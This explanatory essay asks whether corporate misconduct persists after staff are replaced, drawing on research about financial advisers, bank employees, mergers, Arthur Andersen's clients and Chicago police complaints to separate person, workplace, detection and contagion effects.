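# Does corporate misconduct survive when the people are replaced?

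## What a change of staff can show about the source of misconduct

Corporate misconduct is behavior by a company's managers or employees that breaks a law, a regulation or a duty to clients. Examples range from falsifying accounts to a broker trading in a client's account without permission. When misconduct comes to light, the company usually dismisses the people it caught or the board replaces the chief executive, and sometimes the company also brings in a new audit firm. This response assumes that the wrongdoing comes from dishonest individuals and should stop when they leave. If it comes instead from the organization, for example from its pay plan or from what its managers overlook, the replacements should sooner or later behave as their predecessors did.

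Staff turnover is a common but imperfect test of whether misconduct comes from individuals or from the institution. An observer can compare the rates of misconduct before and after the change, but the difference is hard to interpret because replacing staff usually changes several things at once.

Four terms help to distinguish the possible causes. A *person effect* is the part of a misconduct rate that follows an individual from one workplace to another. A *workplace effect* is the part that stays with the organization whoever works there. *Selection* means that certain people join, stay in or leave certain organizations. It creates no misconduct, but it determines where people inclined to misconduct work. *Contagion*, which economists also call a peer effect, is a rise in one person's misconduct caused by the conduct of coworkers. Contagion is hard to attribute to either the people or the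 organization, because it spreads through people but can continue after all of them have left if each group of employees passes the habit on before leaving.

### Why similar coworkers prove little

Offenders tend to cluster. *Work Environment and Individual Background* (Ichino and Maggi, 2000) describes an example from the personnel files of a large Italian bank. In an average year between 1975 and 1995, the bank recorded and punished misconduct by 0.7 percent of its employees in the north of Italy and by 1.5 percent of those in the south, even though they had the same employer. People who grew up in the south may have brought different attitudes to work. The more diligent employees may have moved north or been posted there by the head office. Employees in southern branches may have copied one another, or something about the local surroundings may have made misconduct more tempting.

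A pair of averages is consistent with all of these explanations. The econometrician Charles Manski called this difficulty the reflection problem. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. An observer who knows nothing about optics cannot tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or some outside event moves both. Watching more people in front of mirrors would not help.

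Comparing each employee's misconduct with the average in that employee's branch cannot show whether misconduct is contagious, however much data is available. Suppose one branch has a misconduct rate of 8 percent and another has a rate of 2 percent. The best estimate of an employee's chance of misconduct is 8 percent in the first branch and 2 percent in the second, so individual misconduct appears to rise one for one with the group's. This would happen whatever the cause, because the branch average is calculated from the employees' own conduct. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, proved general versions of this result and warned that an unwary researcher would mistake the tautology for evidence of social influence. He concluded that records of behavior are too weak to settle the matter alone, and that experiments and people's own accounts of why they act are also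 needed.

Removing one offender also lowers the rate of misconduct among the coworkers who stay if misconduct is contagious, but not if the firm merely attracted people prone to it or if everyone responds separately to the same bad incentive. One way to tell these explanations apart is to study employees whose coworkers changed for reasons unrelated to them. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) does this using mergers between firms of financial advisers. Another way is to follow people who change workplaces.

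### The additive model and the people who move

The competing causes fit into one equation:

Mᵢⱼₜ = aᵢ + wⱼ + pᵢⱼₜ + eᵢⱼₜ

The misconduct M of person i at workplace j in year t is the sum of the person effect a, the workplace effect w, the influence p of that year's coworkers, and chance, e. This equation assumes that a given workplace adds the same number of points to everybody's rate.

The method for separating a from w comes from research on wages. *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms* (Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis, 1999) used records of over one million French workers and more than five hundred thousand employers to divide pay into a part that belongs to the worker and a part that belongs to the firm. *Firm Wage Effects* (Kline, 2024), a review of later work, describes the person effect as portable and the firm effect as non-portable. If an employee never changes jobs, we observe only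 the sum of the two effects and can't separate them. An employee who moves keeps the same a but gets a new w, so the change in their outcome, averaged over many movers to cancel out chance, measures the difference between the two workplaces.

In an invented example, 8 percent of Firm A's employees and 2 percent of Firm B's commit misconduct in an average year, a gap of six points. Some employees then switch firms. The rate among those who move from A to B falls from 8 percent to 4, and the rate among those who move from B to A rises from 2 percent to 6. The people are the same before and after the move, so the four-point change in each direction is due to the workplace. The other two points of the gap are due to differences between the people, which can be seen within either firm. At Firm B, the arrivals from A have a rate of 4 percent, while the original staff have a rate of 2 percent under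 the same rules and managers. The method measures only differences between workplaces, so one workplace has to be set to zero. If the workplace effect w is 0 at Firm B, it is 4 at Firm A, and the personal effect a is 4 for A's original staff and 2 for B's.

Statisticians call terms such as a and w *fixed effects*. A fixed effect absorbs everything constant about one person, firm, place or period, without anyone having to list it. In a comparison with a fixed effect for each firm, an adviser's rate is measured against the average for the adviser's own firm. The firm's clientele and location affect both numbers, so they drop out. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) goes further and uses one fixed effect for every combination of firm, county and year, so it compares an adviser who has a record of misconduct only with colleagues in the same firm, county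 and year. A single fixed effect for a firm cannot absorb changes during the period, such as a harsh sales target brought in halfway through.

To account for changes that affect everyone, researchers can use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group. Suppose that in the year of the moves a new law lowers misconduct by one percentage point everywhere. The misconduct rate now falls five points among people who move from A to B, from 8 percent to 3 percent, and one point among those who stay at A, from 8 percent to 7 percent. Subtracting the stayers' one point from the movers' five leaves the four points due to the workplace. This is valid only if the movers' rate would have changed by the same amount as the stayers' had they not moved, a condition economists call parallel trends. As Kline points out, the mover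 method is in effect a difference-in-differences comparison with thousands of possible destinations.

The four points that "belong to the workplace" include both w and p, because a person who moves from A to B leaves behind A's coworkers as well as its rules and targets. They could even be all p. Suppose that each employee's rate rises by two thirds of a point for every point on the coworkers' average. Coworkers at A average six points more than coworkers at B, so moving from A to B would lower an employee's rate by four points. Contagion would then explain the movers' entire change, with no effect from rules and targets. This distinction hardly matters for one employee who is changing jobs, but it matters a great deal for a board that is thinking of replacing the entire staff.

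Ichino and Maggi tried to draw this distinction at the Italian bank, where 41 percent of the employees changed branch at least once. After allowing for lasting differences between branches, they found that a mover's misconduct and absenteeism rose and fell with those of the new coworkers. They estimated that individual background contributed most to the gap between north and south, coworkers and selection contributed less, and local conditions overall contributed nothing. They advise taking the exact numbers "with a grain of salt" because the estimates depend on restrictive assumptions. The bank's files also mixed fraud and theft with late arrivals and unexplained absences, so a pattern found for lateness may not apply to forging accounts.

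### Where the inference breaks

People do not change jobs at random, though some of the patterns are harmless. Egan and colleagues report that advisers with records of misconduct tend to move to firms that already employ more such advisers, a pattern they call "matching on misconduct." The additive model can accommodate this because it allows any relation between the kind of person and the kind of firm. Its estimates become misleading when people move because their conduct has just changed, or because their employer has just caught them. For example, an employee might offend, on average, in 8 years out of 100 and be dismissed after one of the bad years. His recorded rate is 100 percent in the year before the move, and his expected rate is 8 percent in the year after, even if the new firm is exactly like the old one. A careless analyst will conclude that the new firm improved his conduct.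 Wage researchers check for this problem by plotting several years of earnings before each move, and Kline reports that workers who go to high-paying firms show no unusual earnings growth beforehand. The equivalent check would often fail for misconduct, since misconduct is itself a common reason for leaving.

People who move may also differ from those who stay before they move. At the Italian bank, employees who changed branch had already been less inclined to shirk than the colleagues they left behind, whichever direction they moved in. Suppose the people who leave Firm A had a misconduct rate of 6 percent there, when the firm's average was 8 percent, and have a rate of 4 percent at Firm B. Their rate fell by two percentage points, but an analyst who can compare it only with Firm A's average will report a fall of four.

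The model also assumes that past employers have no lasting effect, so somebody who spends five years at Firm A and then returns to Firm B should behave exactly like a colleague who never left. This seems roughly right for wages. Kline cites Italian evidence that a worker's previous employer has a negligible influence on starting pay outside law and banking. Whether it holds for misconduct is in dispute. A clerk who learned at Firm A to backdate documents may go on doing so at Firm B. In that case, the two points that looked like character would be an effect of the old workplace. Following the movers for several years would help distinguish the two explanations, since a habit may fade in a firm with less misconduct while a stable trait should not.

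Estimates of workplace effects can also be imprecise because misconduct is rare and few people move between any two firms. If fifty employees move from A to B and their true rate is 4 percent, we would expect two offenders among them in a year. One offender more or fewer shifts the measured rate by two percentage points, which is half of the workplace effect in the example. Even large wage datasets have few movers per route. In the data from the Veneto region of Italy that Kline examines, 197,572 movers are spread over 150,417 routes from one firm to another, so most routes have a single mover. These errors inflate estimates of how much firms differ overall, because that calculation squares each firm's estimate, so errors in either direction add to the apparent differences. Economists call this limited mobility bias. It makes workplaces look more different from one another than they are,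 and it hides part of any tendency for high-effect people to gather in high-effect firms. Where no movers connect two groups of firms, nobody can compare their levels.

The method's early results also give its users reason to be careful. The original French study concluded that differences in pay between industries came mostly from differences between the people working in them. Later work, which solved the equations exactly, traced that conclusion to a computational shortcut and found substantial differences between firms.

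Finally, the effects of person and firm may not be additive. Suppose that a sales target tempts only ambitious employees. Their rate of misconduct is 2 percent without the target and 12 percent with it, while everyone else's is 2 percent either way. The target's measured effect then depends on what share of the movers are ambitious, and the misconduct comes from the combination of person and firm. If the effects were additive, a move from workplace A to workplace B should undo the effect of a move from B to A, so asymmetry is a sign that they aren't additive. Ichino and Ichino, in *Culture, Discrimination and Individual Productivity*, found a marked asymmetry between the regions of a large Italian firm. Employees who moved from north to south fully adopted the higher southern rate of misconduct, while those who moved from south to north adapted only partly to the lower northern rate. Either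 the two groups of movers were different kinds of people, or people pick up misconduct more readily than they drop it.

The additive form fits wages well. Kline estimates that it captures about 84 percent of the true variation in pay changes when workers move, on the Veneto routes between firms that have at least two movers and allow a test. There is little reason to expect it to fit misconduct as well, because misconduct often needs an opportunity as well as an inclination.

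### Misconduct that nobody records

Everything so far has treated the rate of misconduct as something an observer can see. What observers have is a record. Egan and colleagues count certain kinds of disclosure on a public register, and the Italian bank's files hold only episodes that its personnel office noticed and punished. The relation between the two quantities is simple:

recorded misconduct = true misconduct × chance of discovery

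Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 break the rules in a given year. The company discovers 30 percent of them, so it records 30 offenders. A new chief executive then dismisses a large part of the staff and strengthens the compliance department. Now 50 employees break the rules and the company discovers 60 percent of them, so it again records 30 offenders. Misconduct has halved, but the record doesn't reflect this because the discovery rate has doubled. If the new management instead loses interest in finding offenders and discovers only 15 of the original 100, the number recorded falls by half even though just as many employees break the rules.

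Tracking employees who change firms does not solve the problem of uneven detection. If Firm B discovers offenses half as often as Firm A, an employee who moves from A to B and behaves identically at both will have a recorded misconduct rate of 8 percent at A and 4 percent at B, making B look cleaner. Ichino and Maggi tested a related possibility, that the bank was harsher on southerners, and concluded that discrimination was not a main cause of the regional gap.

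*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen. Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, collapsed after the scandal at the energy company Enron, whose accounts it had audited. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen in 2001. They now had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched among them for the next Enron. The study considers only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. If Andersen's clients had been as honest as other companies, any higher rate of exposed fraud among them reflects better detection. Suppose, for illustration, that fraud surfaced at 3 percent of Andersen's former clients and at 1 percent of other companies.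 Ordinary scrutiny would then find at most a third of all fraud, since even intense scrutiny misses some.

One third is close to the study's best estimate, 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. The figure varies with the definition of fraud, from 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed to 0.52 for cases that led to enforcement releases by the US securities regulator. On this basis, Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The detected cases from which they extrapolate are allegations that the companies settled before any court ruled on intent. The estimate also depends on Andersen's clients having been ordinary companies, for which Dyck and colleagues rely on earlier research and their own comparisons of the firms.

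A discovery rate that low can change a great deal. A company where 9 percent of the staff offend and a third of the offenders are discovered has a recorded rate of 3 percent. So does a company where 6 percent offend and half are discovered. New managers and new auditors are likely to raise the chance of discovery because they have less reason to protect old decisions. In their first years, they may also add their predecessors' offenses to the count. Dating each offense by when it took place, as the Andersen study does, helps, but only the old offenses have then been reviewed by a second group of people.

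### The four comparisons

An organization can keep or change its people, and it can keep or change its institutions (the rules, targets, pay and supervision), which makes four cases. In the example of the two invented firms, Firm A starts at 8 percent. Changing its people means replacing all of them with people like those at Firm B, and changing its institutions means adopting Firm B's rules and targets. The table gives the rate at which Firm A settles in each case under two explanations of the four workplace points, both of which fit the movers' record perfectly.

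| Firm A's people | Firm A's institution | If rules and targets explain the four points | If coworkers explain the four points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 8% | 8% |
| Changed | Kept | 6% | 2% |
| Kept | Changed | 4% | 8% |
| Changed | Changed | 2% | 2% |

The staff account for only two points of the gap, but contagion triples their effect, which is why the second row shows 2 percent. When every employee's rate includes two thirds of the coworkers' average, a difference of two points in the employees themselves becomes a difference of six points in the group.

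Changing both the staff and the incentives is the least informative case, because the misconduct rate falls to 2 percent under either explanation. Companies in trouble are often tempted to do this, for good reasons. A company that changes neither can serve as the unaffected group that a difference-in-differences comparison needs. To separate the explanations, researchers need cases in which one changes and the other stays the same. A company may dismiss offenders and leave its targets alone, as the American bank Wells Fargo did for years, or it may keep its staff and rewrite the pay plan. Human organizations rarely provide clean cases of either kind, but researchers can create them at will with AI agents, which are AI models equipped with tools and instructions for long tasks.

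The table shows where the rates settle, but contagion may take years to get there. Suppose the new employees of Firm A are influenced by the previous year's practice, which they learn from departing staff during a handover. Under the coworker explanation, the rate then falls from 8 percent to 6 in the first year, 4.7 in the second and 3.8 in the third, and eventually to 2. Under the explanation from rules and targets, it falls to 6 percent and stays there. Researchers who stopped after one year would therefore find 6 percent in either case. Manski cautions that researchers who rely on such delays usually have no evidence about how long the delays are.

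## Dismissed offenders and the firms that rehire them

When a firm dismisses an offender, whatever part of the misconduct was due to that person moves with them to their next employer. Whether total misconduct falls depends on who hires the offender, what that workplace is like and who fills the vacancy. Researchers can rarely follow such moves, because most employers keep disciplinary records private. American financial advisers are the main exception. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees brokerage firms under authority from Congress, lists each adviser's past employers, complaints, penalties and dismissals on a free website called BrokerCheck.

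### Repeat offenders

Egan and colleagues used BrokerCheck to build a panel of about 1.2 million advisers, covering everyone on the register between 2005 and 2015. FINRA sorts disclosures into 23 categories, and some, such as personal bankruptcy, imply no wrongdoing. Egan and colleagues count six as misconduct: settled customer disputes, customer disputes that ended in an award or judgment, final regulatory actions, final civil actions, final criminal dispositions, and job departures after allegations. They leave out complaints that are pending, withdrawn or denied. By this definition, 0.6 percent of advisers receive a new misconduct disclosure in an average year, and about 7 percent have at least one on their record. The median settlement is $40,000.

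Misconduct is concentrated among a small group of advisers. Among currently registered advisers with a record, 27 percent have two or more disclosures. If misconduct were distributed at random, the figure would be about 2 percent. Egan and colleagues contrast this with medicine, where malpractice is about as common in any one year as adviser misconduct but affects more than half of American physicians at some point.

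Their central estimate is that an adviser with a record is 2.4 percentage points more likely to receive a new disclosure in a given year than colleagues at the same firm in the same county. Adding this to the average rate of 0.6 percent gives 3 percent, or five times the average. The extra risk fades slowly. An adviser's chance of another disclosure is 11 percent one year after an offense, about 4 percent after five years and 1.5 percent after nine. Some of the early peak may come from single cases that produced disclosures in two calendar years, but that can hardly explain the higher risk in the ninth year.

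Differences between firms can't explain this gap, so much of it, though probably not all, seems to come from the person. People in the same branch may do different jobs, and those who never meet clients have little chance to mislead them. The gap persists when Egan and colleagues look only at advisers who deal with clients, and it is 1.4 points when they also account for each adviser's revenue, assets and quality rating. Supervisors may also watch known offenders more closely and so catch more of their misconduct. Part of the gap may come from habits learned at an earlier employer.

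### Who hires them

Firms do punish misconduct. Of the advisers with a new misconduct disclosure, 48 percent have left their firm by the following year, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. However, 44 percent of those who leave after misconduct find another advisory job within a year, not far below the 52 percent for those who leave with no recent misconduct. The table combines these rates.

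| One year later | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| At the same firm | 52% | 81% |
| At another advisory firm | 21% | 10% |
| Out of the industry | 27% | 9% |

Nearly three quarters of offenders are still in the industry a year later, most of them with the same employer. A rough calculation by Egan and colleagues suggests why firms keep so many. A recent offender is about ten percentage points more likely than other advisers to offend again in the next year, and the mean settlement is $550,000, so a dismissal saves about $55,000 in expected settlements. Advisers who kept their jobs after misconduct brought in about $52,000 a year more than those who lost them. The two amounts are nearly equal, so a firm that cares only about profit has little reason to dismiss a productive offender.

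Compared with other advisers who left the same firm at the same time, offenders who move join firms that are smaller, pay almost $15,000 a year less and employ more people with misconduct records. These firms are also more lenient with their existing staff, so a dismissed offender tends to face a lower risk of losing the new job after another offense. At a firm whose misconduct rate is one standard deviation above average, a new disclosure raises an adviser's chance of leaving by 24 percentage points, about nine points less than at an average firm.

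This comparison could mislead, because advisers with clean records often change jobs for a better offer, while offenders may have no choice. Egan and colleagues therefore looked separately at firms that dissolved, where everyone had to find a new job. Recent offenders from these firms were 16 to 23 percentage points less likely than their former colleagues to find another advisory job, compared with a gap of 8 to 10 points among ordinary leavers. The offenders who found one still went to smaller firms with more misconduct. Who chooses to leave therefore doesn't explain the matching, and the labor market may punish offenders more than the ordinary comparison suggests.

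Tolerance of misconduct may start with a firm's executives. Egan and colleagues report that advisers are more than twice as likely to commit misconduct at firms whose executives or officers have records of it. After accounting for other features of the firm, the increase is about 40 percent, or 0.22 percentage points on an average rate of 0.6 percent. This is a correlation, and executives with records may simply prefer firms where misconduct is more common. The researchers also know who owned and ran each firm in 2015 but not in earlier years.

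Clients could put such firms out of business by looking up advisers on BrokerCheck, but many probably don't know it exists. Misconduct is more common at firms with retail clients, and in counties with more retirees and fewer college graduates. Firms that charge commissions also employ more advisers with misconduct records. Egan and colleagues conclude that some firms "specialize" in misconduct and serve unsophisticated customers, while others compete on a clean reputation.

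### Mergers, and the difference between a firm and an industry

After a merger, the new management decides which employees to keep. In *Misconduct Synergies*, Tookes and Yimfor (2025) found that new disclosures of employee misconduct fall by 17 to 22 percent after mergers between investment advisory firms. According to the trade article *Employee Misconduct Declines Post-Merger*, they examined 510 mergers between 2011 and 2020 and compared the three years before each merger with the three years after. Much of the decline occurred because employees of the acquired firms who had bad records left. Both the buyers and the firms they bought had better records than the industry average before the mergers.

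Tookes and Yimfor (2021), in an earlier draft of *Misconduct Synergies*, separated the effect of departures from better behavior. They first matched each merged firm with a "pseudo merged firm" of similar size, location and disclosure history for a difference-in-differences comparison. They then recalculated the merged firms' records as if every leaver who found work elsewhere in the industry had stayed, counting the disclosures those people received at their new employers. On this basis misconduct did not fall, and in some calculations it rose, so the merged firms had improved because offenders had left and continued to offend elsewhere. This also explains how misconduct can fall after a merger even if some of the remaining staff pick up bad habits from new coworkers.

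The recalculation assumes that the leavers would have behaved the same way if they had stayed. If their new employers were more lenient, they may have offended more often than they would have at the merged firm, and closer supervision at the merged firm would account for part of the improvement. Either way, Tookes and Yimfor note in the 2025 version that many of the leavers remain in the industry and that mergers play an important part in redistributing misconduct across firms.

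One firm's misconduct rate can therefore fall much more than the industry's. Suppose a firm dismisses 50 advisers who each have a 6 percent chance of committing misconduct in a year, and replaces them with 50 newcomers whose chance is 1 percent. The firm's expected number of offenses from these posts drops from 3 a year to 0.5. Suppose also that 22 of the dismissed advisers, or 44 percent, find jobs at a lenient firm that would otherwise have left the posts empty, and that working there raises anyone's chance of misconduct by four percentage points. These 22 now have a 10 percent chance each, so they are expected to commit 2.2 offenses a year. The industry's total therefore falls only from 3 to 2.7. If 25 had found such jobs, it would have stayed at 3.

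The example depends on other employers being free to hire the offenders, and AI models have no comparable labor market. The four points is the least certain number in the example, because Egan and colleagues show where offenders go but not how much the move changes their conduct.

### Advisers who change regulator

Even the 27 percent of offenders who leave the industry, as Egan and colleagues define it, may still be selling financial products. BrokerCheck covers people registered with FINRA, but other regulators oversee investment advisers and insurance agents. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*, combined records for all three groups. About 457,000 people gave up their FINRA registration between 2012 and 2022 and did not return, and roughly 27 percent were still registered with another financial regulator. Of the leavers who appeared under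 another regulator within a year, 79 percent held an insurance license. Almost 14 percent of the former brokers in insurance had a record of misconduct, about twice the share among current brokers.

Of these former brokers, 92 percent held licenses to sell annuities, retirement products whose payout often depends on financial markets. Fewer than 15 percent could sell products such as home insurance, so few could have switched from investments to car insurance, a move that could have protected the public. Honigsberg and colleagues describe a broker whom FINRA barred in 2008 over allegations that he had lost his clients' money and then sent them false account statements. The federal commodities regulator later fined him $150,000. In 2022 he still held five kinds of insurance license in Florida, including one for variable annuities.

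Insurance regulators also keep much poorer records. No national website lets consumers look up an insurance agent's misconduct. Most states declined to give Honigsberg and colleagues such data, often because it was confidential or nobody tracked it. The researchers had to rely on complaints published by Texas and on the infractions that former brokers must report to FINRA for two years after leaving. They found that former brokers with a history of misconduct continued to have higher rates of it in insurance. Many offenses in insurance presumably never appear in any record a researcher could find.

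In 2018 FINRA proposed that firms should need its approval before hiring brokers with a substantial history of misconduct. In 2019 it proposed restrictions on firms that employ unusually many of them, including a requirement to set aside money for customers' claims. Targeted brokers then became more likely to leave than similar colleagues in the same firm, county and year. Of those who left, 98 percent were still licensed to sell insurance when Honigsberg and colleagues traced them, so the rules' main effect was arguably to move them to weaker supervision. The true share is probably lower, because the main sample seems to include only people who still held some registration in 2022, which would leave out offenders who quit finance altogether.

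### When honest advisers leave

Advisers with no disciplinary record also leave more often when misconduct has occurred at their firm. In *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions*, Gelman and Shoham (2026) call these advisers honest and track their departures using records from 2004 to 2019. At firms with no misconduct in a given year, 15.3 percent of honest advisers left, compared with 17.8 percent at firms where misconduct had occurred. Turnover among advisers with disciplinary records hardly changed unless they had committed the new misconduct themselves.

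Gelman and Shoham calculate each firm's misconduct frequency by dividing the year's cases by the number of advisers. When that frequency rises by one standard deviation, or 5.15 percentage points, an honest adviser's chance of leaving in the following year rises by 2.45 percentage points more than a dishonest adviser's. Their headline estimate, that honest advisers are 14.6 percent more likely to leave after misconduct rises, is this 2.45-point difference divided by average turnover, which is 16.8 percent a year. With stricter controls for local conditions and changes at the firm, the estimate falls to 11.8 percent.

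A rise of 5.15 percentage points is also very large compared with the average frequency of 0.8 percent. One extra case would almost produce that rise at a firm with 20 advisers, but a firm with 1,000 advisers would need more than 50. For a rise of one percentage point, the difference between honest and dishonest advisers is only about half a percentage point.

Gelman and Shoham think that honest advisers leave to protect their reputations. This fits their finding that the reaction is about 50 percent larger when they measure misconduct in the adviser's own county, where clients are more likely to hear of it. Honest advisers are also more likely to leave after cases that involve senior staff or attract press coverage. Those who leave choose firms with less misconduct. Gelman and Shoham judged that neither layoffs nor recruitment by rival firms was the main cause of the pattern. Some advisers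 with clean records may also have committed undiscovered offenses and want to leave before an investigation reaches them.

High turnover after a scandal does not prove that a firm is cleaning up, because voluntary departures of this kind can leave it with a worse staff than before. Suppose a firm has 1,000 advisers, 70 of them with misconduct records. A one-standard-deviation rise in misconduct would lead about 23 more honest advisers to leave than if they had reacted as dishonest ones do. If their posts stay empty, the share of advisers with records rises only from 7 percent to 7.2 percent. If the firm fills all 23 posts with people whom other firms dismissed for misconduct, the share rises to 9.3 percent, so most of the increase comes from the new hires. Gelman and Shoham find signs of this at the county level. In counties where the share of honest advisers leaving after misconduct is one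 standard deviation higher, dishonest advisers newly hired by tolerant firms make up a 6.9 percent larger share of all local advisers.

### How much removal could achieve

Chalfin and Kaplan (2020), in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, estimated how much the Chicago police would benefit if they could remove their worst officers for good and no other force rehired them. They ranked officers hired between 2000 and 2007 by the complaints they received during their first 18 months, the standard probationary period, and simulated replacing the worst 10 percent with officers from the middle fifth of the ranking. Complaints about the use of force would have fallen by only 6 percent over the next ten years.

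Their finding that 10 percent of Chicago officers accounted for 70 percent of force complaints over five years seems to conflict with this, but it ranks officers in hindsight, and the concentration is partly due to chance and the small number of complaints. There were 2,566 force complaints and 11,283 officers, so most officers would have had none however the complaints were distributed. The top 2 percent of officers accounted for 26 percent of the complaints. When Chalfin and Kaplan assigned the complaints to officers at random, the top 2 percent still accounted for 18 percent.

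Early records are also a weak guide to later conduct. Of the 2 percent of officers with the most force complaints during probation, 18 percent were in the top 2 percent over the following decade, and just over a quarter were in the top 10 percent. Officers at the 90th percentile during probation received 2.76 complaints each over the next ten years, compared with 1.67 for the median officer, so replacing one of them with a median officer would prevent about one complaint a decade.

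A longer record predicts future complaints better. Removing the 5 percent of officers with the worst five-year complaint records would have prevented slightly more than a tenth of force complaints over the next six and a half years. But the department would have had to keep these officers for five years first, and dismissing people is harder once probation ends. Even these estimates may be too high, because Chalfin and Kaplan did not account for an officer's precinct or shift, and a replacement sent to the same difficult streets might attract many of the same complaints. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, as some are unfounded and many incidents never lead to one.

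Removal might achieve more among financial advisers, whose records cover their whole careers. If the gap of 2.4 percentage points between advisers with and without records holds across the industry, the averages that Egan and colleagues report imply a misconduct rate of roughly 0.43 percent a year for those without records. Replacing every adviser who has a record with one who doesn't would then lower the industry's rate from 0.60 percent to 0.43, a fall of 29 percent. This substantial gain would require removing about one adviser in fourteen and keeping them all out of insurance too. By the same estimate, about two thirds of each year's misconduct comes from advisers with previously clean records, whom a rule based on past offenses can't identify in advance.

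Past records may be more useful for picking out a few extreme cases. Rozema and Schanzenbach (2018), who also studied Chicago, found that civilian allegations strongly predict later civil rights lawsuits, especially for the worst officers. Dismissals could also deter misconduct by the remaining officers, an effect Chalfin and Kaplan deliberately left out of their simulation. They think this effect could be far larger than the direct effect of removing the offenders, provided the department also holds its other officers to account.

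## How misconduct spreads between coworkers

After regulators expelled the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont, many of its advisers moved to other firms. According to Dimmock and colleagues, the advisers' new coworkers soon began committing frauds similar to Stratton Oakmont's. If the advisers caused this, closing the firm stopped its offenses but spread its methods to other firms. However, firms willing to hire from Stratton Oakmont may already have employed people inclined to fraud. FINRA nevertheless places extra requirements on firms that employ many people from disciplined firms.

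### What one colleague can pass on to another

An adviser with a clean record might learn a technique from a colleague, such as how to trade excessively in a client's account for the commissions without attracting attention. If everyone in the office sells risky products to retirees, the adviser may also come to see the practice as normal. Or an adviser may notice that a colleague kept his job after a complaint and conclude that the risk is small. In the version of their study published in 2018, Dimmock and colleagues add that norms not directly about misconduct, such as intense competition or contempt for clients, could have the same effect.

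These differences matter to a firm that dismisses an offender, because the dismissal shows colleagues that misconduct gets punished but doesn't make them forget a technique they have learned. All of these explanations predict that people who meet offenders will offend more, so that pattern alone can't distinguish them. Researchers would also need to know whether the colleagues copied the same method and whether they stopped after the firm punished the first offender. The frauds that followed Stratton Oakmont's closure were similar, which suggests that techniques spread, but this is only an anecdote.

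Evidence from restaurants suggests that the risk of getting caught affects how theft spreads between coworkers. Olin Business School's *Olin research* (2019) describes a study by Chan and colleagues of more than 83,000 servers at 1,049 restaurants. They used an algorithm to flag probable theft in seven years of sales records. Servers who worked with thieves tended to steal more. But they held back on days when a coworker was stealing a lot, apparently because they feared that management would catch everyone. If they had simply been imitating their coworkers, they would have stolen more on those days.

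### Using mergers to test for contagion

Dimmock and colleagues studied 483 mergers between advisory firms from 1999 to 2011 to separate contagion from selection. A merger gives advisers new coworkers they did not choose, but only at branches that the merged firm combines.

The 2015 draft illustrates the design with two invented firms. Acquirer Firm has branches in Atlanta, Boston and Chicago, and Target Firm has branches in Boston, Chicago and Detroit. After the merger, the firm combines the two Boston branches and the two Chicago branches, while the advisers in Atlanta and Detroit keep the same coworkers. Suppose that only Acquirer's Boston advisers have a history of misconduct. Target's Boston advisers now work with them, while Target's Chicago advisers have new coworkers with clean records. If misconduct is contagious, Target's Boston advisers should later offend more than Target's Chicago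 advisers.

Both groups worked for the same firm and went through the same merger, so if Target sold itself because of a bad reputation, for example, that applies to both. The regression makes this kind of comparison with merger-firm fixed effects, one for the acquirer's advisers and one for the target's in each merger. These absorb everything that advisers from the same firm have in common, including the firm's old pay plan and its reasons for merging, and leave only differences between branches and individuals. The method would fail if firms chose their merger partners because of conditions at particular branches that also affect misconduct.

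The regression tests whether an adviser is more likely to commit misconduct in the three years after the merger if the new colleagues' misconduct rate over the three years before it was above the sample average of 1.14 percent. It controls for the adviser's own record, the old coworkers' record, the size of both groups, the type of firm, and the adviser's age, gender, experience and assets under management. The new colleagues committed their offenses before they met the adviser, so the regression avoids Manski's reflection problem, in which the adviser's influence on colleagues can be mistaken for their influence on the adviser.

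In the draft, the estimated effect of 0.330 on a logarithmic scale multiplies the odds of misconduct by about 1.39. Because misconduct is rare, this amounts to a 38 percent higher risk. The published version puts the increase at 37 percent. Dimmock and Gerken (2018) give the same figure in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, counting customer complaints that ended in a lost arbitration or a settlement of at least $10,000.

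The absolute increase is small. The draft gives these rates for advisers who had no misconduct on record in the three years before the merger:

| Old coworkers' misconduct rate | New colleagues' rate below average | New colleagues' rate above average |
|---|---|---|
| Below average | 1.51% | 2.42% |
| Above average | 1.99% | 2.41% |

Even in the groups that met the worst colleagues, more than 97 percent of advisers had no recorded misconduct over the next three years. Accounting for the firm and the other characteristics in the regression removes more than a third of the 60 percent gap in the first row. In a linear version of the regression, the increase is 0.6 percentage points.

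The misconduct rate was 1.99 percent for advisers whose old coworkers had a high misconduct rate and who gained cleaner colleagues in the merger, compared with 1.51 percent for advisers whose old and new coworkers both had good records. This fits Dimmock and Gerken's view that people pick up bad behavior from coworkers more easily than good behavior. However, many of the old coworkers probably moved into the combined branch too, so their influence may have continued. The two groups of advisers may also have been different to begin with.

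### Could something else explain the result?

Dimmock and colleagues first ran a placebo test. They randomly assigned each adviser to one of the merged firm's combined branches and estimated the effect again. If a feature of the firms or the statistical method had produced the result, these randomly assigned coworkers should have had a similar effect. Over 5,000 repetitions, the average estimate was −0.006 and the largest was 0.155, less than half the actual estimate of 0.330. Any other explanation therefore has to involve differences between branches of the same firm.

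Supervision could be one such difference, since a lax supervisor might have allowed misconduct before the merger and then allowed the newcomers to offend too. But the effect of the new colleagues hardly changed when Dimmock and colleagues accounted for supervisors with a record of misconduct (0.318) or left supervisors out of the sample (0.317). The effect was also similar in the published study's test of advisers who kept the same supervisor through the merger, according to a translated article on HRTechChina. Supervisors do seem to have a separate influence. In *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter estimate that differences between individual supervisors explain as much of the variation in branch misconduct as differences between firms do.

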